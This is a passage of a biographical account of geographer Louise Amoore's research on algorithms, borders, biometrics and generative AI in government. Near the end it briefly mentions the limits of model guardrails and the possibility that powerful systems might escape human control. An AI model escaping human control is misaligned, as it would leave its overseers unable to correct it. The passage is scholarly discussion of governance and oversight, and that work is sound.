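Amoore first appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 26 November 2014, to discuss biometrics (*Oral evidence*, 2014). She wanted the law to treat all biometric data, including faces in tagged photographs, as sensitive personal data, because such data can reveal details such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. Stricter rules on storage and processing would then apply. She also asked MPs to rethink consent. She said Adidas was using YouTube videos to work out what its ideal future customer looked like, and it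 was hard to say that the people in them had agreed to that.

She also criticised how governments procure these systems. The people who write matching algorithms had told her that a match is only probable and that the buyer must choose how many false matches to tolerate. But large suppliers often buy the small companies that do this work and sell governments a finished system, so officials never speak to the people who know its limits. She suggested changing the procurement rules. She wanted a person to intervene before an automated match had serious consequences, and noted that European data protection law already gave some protection.

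At the hearing on algorithms in decision-making, on 14 November 2017, Amoore called for an independent, interdisciplinary body to oversee them. Her researchers had been at Britain's border targeting centre in Manchester when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was also visiting. The regulator could ask how staff used personal data but not what kind of analysis they performed. The new body would help fill that gap, and Amoore also saw a need for somewhere people could seek redress.

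Jennings and Hetan Shah, of the Royal Statistical Society, preferred to rely on each industry's regulator. Jennings argued that if an algorithm recommends an unfair electricity tariff, the energy regulator should deal with it. Amoore replied that algorithms move between industries, and gave the example of one designed to detect casino fraud that ends up identifying future criminals. The two proposals are compatible, since a general body could watch for such moves while the energy regulator deals with tariffs. She also raised the possibility of banning inference and correlation from criminal justice. When the chair asked whether this applied to Durham's Hart program, she did not call for a ban, but said that people must be able to question its logic.

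The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) followed on 23 May. The MPs asked the government to consider a legally enforceable "right to explanation" (Trendall, 2018, *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude*). They also wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to evaluate tools for tackling bias (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*). In both proposals, the MPs showed more faith in explaining and correcting algorithms than Amoore had.

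Still, the committee wanted explanations good enough for a reasonable person to challenge a decision, which is close to her idea of accountability. At the same hearing, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had described one way to provide them. A bank could tell a rejected applicant what would have led it to approve the loan, such as a higher income. This does not require examining the algorithm's inner workings, and it reveals one of the alternatives that Amoore says a single output hides. But the applicant would not learn whether the bank's threshold is fair.

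### The Home Office's ethics group

Amoore joined the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, on 26 March 2018 (Home Office, *Biometrics and Forensic Ethics Group Members*, 2018). Applications had opened in July 2017, which may be why some accounts date her membership from that year. The post was unpaid and took 10 to 15 days a year. The group announced her second three-year term in March 2021 (Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, 2021), but she did not complete it. The group's *BFEG meeting minutes* for 6 June 2023 record the "unexpected" resignations of Amoore and Nina Hallowell and give no reason for either.

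The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group advises on DNA, fingerprints, face recognition and large datasets, and it can look at a project before officials have settled the design. This gave Amoore a chance to raise her questions early. Because the group advises collectively, outsiders cannot tell which recommendations were hers. Its power is also limited. According to its *Annual report 2022 to 2024* (2025), the group submitted a charter on the use of AI in July 2023, then held back publication at the request of its sponsors in the Home Office.

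### Honours and editing

The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Amoore a Fellow in July 2023. She was one of 86 people it elected that year, and Durham University says the fellowship recognises her contribution to human geography, a field she had entered from politics. *Cloud Ethics* won the Royal Geographical Society's political geography book prize for 2023. In the same year Falling Walls, a Berlin foundation that promotes research, named her a winner in social sciences and humanities. In her statement for the foundation, she said she hoped a new generation of scholars would study AI systems "up close and in detail".

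Durham's announcement of her election to the British Academy also lists her as a Mercator Fellow at Goethe University Frankfurt, but gives no start date. The German Research Foundation funds these fellowships so that researchers from elsewhere can work with German projects over a longer period. Durham's staff profile lists her, without dates, as a co-editor of *Progress in Human Geography*, which published "Cloud Geographies".

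## The European Research Council project and the Leverhulme Centre, 2020–2026

Amoore wrote *Cloud Ethics* alone but had a team for the work that followed. The European Research Council (ERC) chose her project "Algorithmic Societies: Ethical Life in the Machine Learning Age" (grant 883107) in the 2019 round of its Advanced Grants, which fund established researchers. The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life dates the project 2020–26. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists an eighteen-month second reporting period starting in April 2022. If the first period was as long, work began in October 2020.

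### The project and its method

Amoore wanted to study how algorithms change what a society counts as harmful, risky or normal, whereas much research on AI ethics tries to limit the harm that algorithms do. According to CORDIS's *Understanding the consequences of machine learning algorithms for contemporary societies*, she planned to compare fields that share algorithms but that scholars had not studied together, such as shopping recommendations and criminal justice scores, or cancer treatment and security screening.

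The project's three objectives concern recognition (how systems identify people and things), attribution (how they sort people into groups and assign characteristics to them), and inference about the future. Durham University hopes the work on inference will show where people could build alternatives into a system, especially in criminal justice and health care.

According to CORDIS, by March 2025 the team had published on recognition and attribution, and a journal was reviewing its results on inference. The team had also added case studies on the change from rules to examples, generative adversarial networks (in which one network produces fake data and a second tries to spot it), and transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The achievements it reported to the ERC were articles, a research method and academic events, and did not include a change to any particular system or policy.

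Alexander Campolo, Benjamin Jacobsen and Ludovico Rella worked with Amoore, and S. J. Bennett later joined them as a co-author. Each also published separately, as CORDIS shows. Campolo wrote with Katia Schwerzmann about how authority has shifted from rules to examples. Jacobsen studied synthetic data, which a model generates and developers can use to train other models. Rella worked on the material side of computing, and Bennett wrote with Imo Emah about AI in health care.

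In 2023, Amoore, Campolo, Jacobsen and Rella published an article about their method, "Machine learning, meaning making: On reading computer science texts". They read technical papers as political texts, looking first at why engineers adopted a concept and then at what it might lead a government to believe.

*A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) links "attention" in machine learning to politics. Translation software used to struggle with long sentences because it had to compress each one before translating it. Engineers added an attention mechanism, which lets the software give more weight to the words that matter most at each step. The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, relied on attention alone and processed the parts of a sentence in parallel. Amoore and colleagues see a matching hope in politics that a government with enough data need only find the parts that deserve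 attention. They quote a genomics scientist who said that people wrote the rules for chess but "did not write the rules for biology", so his field had moved to "radical empiricism".

Amoore calls the link between engineering and politics a "resonance" and says explicitly that she does not mean one causes the other. The claim is cautious but hard to test, which is a weakness of the method. An official and an engineer may use similar language without either having influenced the other.

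### The deep border

In *The deep border* (2021), Amoore returned to her article on the biometric border after fifteen years. She gave the paper as the annual lecture of *Political Geography*, the journal that had published the earlier article. It appeared online in November 2021 and in an issue in 2024.

Amoore discusses the case of Amara Majeed, a Muslim American writer and activist. On 25 April 2019 Majeed woke to find that the Sri Lankan authorities had published her photograph among those of people wanted for the Easter Sunday bombings. By Amoore's account, a face-recognition algorithm had scored her similarity to another woman above the threshold for a match. The police issued a correction the same day, but Majeed received racist abuse and death threats.

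In 2006 Amoore argued that people carry the border in their bodies, because officials could check a face or fingerprint anywhere. She now says this "has not quite been borne out". In Majeed's case the algorithm carried the border, and it attached to her a threat that belonged to someone else.

Amoore connects this with the move from hand-written rules to deep neural networks, which have many layers. In image recognition, the first layer may respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges and later ones to parts of objects. A border system that uses such a network can extract features from faces, journeys and sentences alike, and it can group people in ways that match no legal category. Laws that protect named characteristics, such as race, then become harder to apply.

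Amoore's example is an open letter that Majeed had written to Donald Trump three years earlier. She suggests that text-analysis software could connect "Muslim" with the phrase "use my life" and flag a threat, although Majeed was describing her work against hatred. This part of the case is less convincing, because the police correction concerned photographs, and a false face match is the kind of error that the older biometric border would produce.

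Amoore also argues that a failed system can still change what officials think a border is for. Her example is iBorderCtrl, which tried to detect travellers' emotions at the European Union's external border. She may well be right that officials keep an idea after they drop a product. But if neither a system's failure nor its withdrawal limits the deep border, it is hard to know what evidence would show that critics had succeeded.

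Tazzioli's (2024) reply, *If the border is not a downstream of technology*, credits the idea of the biometric border with helping scholars in several disciplines. But she warns of "technohype" in debates about border technology and points out that authorities still register migrants on paper. She also asks which hierarchies these systems enforce and what legal statuses they create. This is a useful correction, because a theory of neural networks does little to explain the problem of a migrant whose case depends on a lost form.

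### Working back from a target

In *Machine learning political orders* (2022), which appeared in a 2023 issue of the *Review of International Studies*, Amoore extended the argument from borders to government in general. She thinks that post-war welfare states and international organisations, like the computers of their time, worked through fixed rules. She connects the rise of neural networks with the weakening of rules-based politics, including Britain's departure from the European Union.

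One of her cases is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled voters for Trump's 2016 campaign. Its models grouped people by features inferred from voter records, social media and commercial data. The campaign then sent black voters messages intended to keep them from voting. Amoore uses the case to show how a political community can become a cluster that others assemble and exploit. She relies partly on a memoir by Christopher Wylie, the company's former head of research, and on an investigation by Channel 4 News. The evidence she cites shows what the campaign tried to do more clearly than how many people it kept from voting.

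The article's most useful idea is "retroactive design", in which designers start with the result they want and adjust the model until it produces it. Suppose a minister caps visas at 50,000 a year. Designers could change the model's weights for income, age and qualifications until it approves about 50,000 applicants. Many combinations of weights would meet the cap, and each would admit different people. Choosing between them is a political decision, but it looks technical if the minister checks only the total. Amoore sums this up as "the solution gets the problem it deserves", reversing a remark by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze.

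Governments could set a cap and work backwards from it with paper forms, so machine learning did not create this habit, though it does make adjustment faster and the choices harder to see. Amoore also says that the process leaves no room to challenge how officials have framed a problem. Her own example of the A-level algorithm counts against this, because the algorithm worked towards a target distribution of grades and the students' protest still succeeded.

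### Generative AI

By 2024 the team had turned to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. *A world model* starts from an essay by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun wanted AI to have a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works that would help it handle situations not covered in its training. Amoore and colleagues reply that generative systems already contain a model of the world in another sense, because their design favours some ways of describing a problem and acting on it.

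The argument depends on the difference between classifiers and generative models. A classifier estimates p(label | image), the probability of a label such as "tank" given a particular image, and people have to label the training images first. A generative model estimates the probability distribution underlying the data. A language model does this one word at a time, by estimating p(next word | previous words), and it can learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text. It then samples from that distribution to produce new text.

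Amoore and colleagues examine a demonstration video from Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis to armies and governments. In the video, a military operator asks a language model for three ways to target enemy equipment, and it offers an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues ask what the model would have to learn before it suggested de-escalation or another look at the evidence. The question is a good one, but the video does not show that the model prevented de-escalation, because the operator had already ruled it out by asking for ways to attack. As with Accenture's border systems, a sales demonstration is also weak evidence of what soldiers do.

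The article also discusses latent space, a model's compressed internal representation of its data. Researchers at Stanford gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, a prompt saying that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". The model completed the sentence with "Polish". Its training text probably included Curie's nationality, but it had to infer from the two examples that the prompt called for a nationality. Amoore and her colleagues conclude that removing nationality from the data would not stop a model from using it, a point Amoore had already made to MPs about race.

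They apply this to asylum. In 2023 the Home Office invited developers to a three-day hackathon to find ways to reduce the backlog of claims. The Home Office had thousands of hours of past interviews that AI might search for trends. The team feared that a model would reduce an individual's account of torture to one more pattern. They could not observe such a system from the inside, so they were warning about a proposal rather than reporting how asylum decisions are made.

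The article also cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the potential to generate harmful content remained latent in the model despite its safety measures. Amoore and colleagues take this as evidence that "guardrails", or controls on a model's behaviour, have serious limits. They also call demands for a pause or moratorium on generative AI "manifestly insufficient". In their view, a pause treats the model as an object outside society, while the ways of governing that the model encourages would continue. They criticise leading developers for talking about future harms instead of their present responsibilities.

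They do not assess how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could accept everything they say about asylum and still want a pause because more powerful systems might escape human control. Two members of the wider circle, Schwerzmann and Campolo, have written about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They published "'Desired behaviors': alignment and the emergence of a machine learning ethics" in 2025, without Amoore as an author.

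### Digital twins and government by prompt

In 2025 Amoore published "Because the twin is not a copy" in *New Media & Society*. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object or place that users keep updating with data from the original. In *The Model Multiple*, a talk at the University of Nottingham, Amoore (2024) took her cases from the factory, the clinic and the battlefield, and said that twins change the spaces they simulate. For example, if a factory's twin predicts that a machine will break, a manager might slow the machine down. If the machine then keeps running, nobody can tell whether the manager prevented a fault or the prediction was wrong.

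Bennett joined the other four for "Politics of the prompt: Government in the age of generative AI" (2025), in *Economy and Society*, which continues an argument the team began in *A world model*. A department that wanted an immigration algorithm used to need immigration data to train it, and critics could examine the data for bias. With a general language model, an official can describe the task in a prompt instead. Engineers call this "zero-shot" learning when the prompt contains no examples, and the team calls the corresponding style of government "zero shot politics". One of their cases was the Cabinet Office's trial of an "AI red box" to draft answers to parliamentary questions. They predicted that when a government uses such a model, even a decision about closing a hospital will be made in a space "always already shaped and delimited by the algorithm".

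Redbox, a British tool that gave civil servants access to several language models in one place, has a more modest official description. According to *Redbox*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the tool had no built-in role in decision-making, and users were responsible for what they asked.

But a tool can influence a decision without making it. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, reports that Redbox could summarise the recommendations in policy documents and had more than 1,000 users across two departments. Another tool, Consult, groups the public's responses to consultations. The government says it does this a thousand times faster than human analysts. An official who reads only the groups may never see an objection that fits none of them. This supports a weaker version of the team's claim, but "always already" goes too far, because officials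 can still read the original responses and analysts could check a sample by hand for what the software missed.

Reporting from 2026 suggests that the question has become more pressing. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) describes plans to use AI to reshape government work and save tens of billions of pounds. Bowie asks whether it is "a solution looking for a problem", which is close to Amoore's point about retroactive design. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Marsh (2026), of the research group AlgorithmWatch, looks beyond obvious errors to subtle bias and how officials prompt chatbots.

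The New Statesman (2026) raises a different worry, that Britain is giving political power to models built in the United States and China. Amoore and colleagues had responded to a similar concern about Palantir's £350 million contract for a National Health Service data platform. They understood why people worried about an American company having access to health records, but thought the models' effect on medical decisions also deserved deep concern. Using a model built in Britain would solve only the first of these problems.

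### The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life

The ERC grant runs out in 2026, but Amoore also directs the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, which the Leverhulme Trust is funding with £10 million over ten years. In 2025 Durham University was one of three winners in the Trust's competition for new research centres, which Durham says focused that year on the social sciences, arts and humanities. Durham launched the centre that autumn with Amoore as director. Its partners are the universities of York, Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and Duke University in North Carolina.

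The Centre has four themes: generativity, image and language, synthetic worlds, and being human. *LCAL Clusters* describes four further groups that work across these themes on decisions, data, publics and forms of life. Edinburgh leads the work on decisions, including how armies combine human judgement with algorithms when they choose targets. Amoore said at the launch that the Centre would remove "some of the common barriers" to interdisciplinary research, and Durham University announced an exchange scheme that lets fellows work at the partner universities.

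The Centre began recruiting with a call for seven research fellows, with applications due by 30 January 2026. It also planned to take on doctoral students and visiting scholars and to hold public events online. Durham's list of Amoore's publications, which runs to 2025, has no authored book after *Cloud Ethics*.

The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life will hold its first annual conference, on latent spaces, in Durham on 14 and 15 April 2027. Amoore chairs the scientific committee, which includes Campolo and Rella, and proposals were due by 30 November 2026. The Centre's call for proposals, *LCAL Conference 2027* (2026), invites technical and quantitative work as well as theory and art. Its questions include who decides what a latent space is, how anyone could govern one, and whether making one visible would make it understandable.

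It also mentions probes, which are usually small models that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to test whether that activity contains information about, say, nationality. With access to a model that a government uses for asylum claims, researchers could use a probe to check directly for what Amoore and colleagues had to infer from experiments on GPT-3. If they found such information, they would still need to find out whether the model uses it when recommending a decision.
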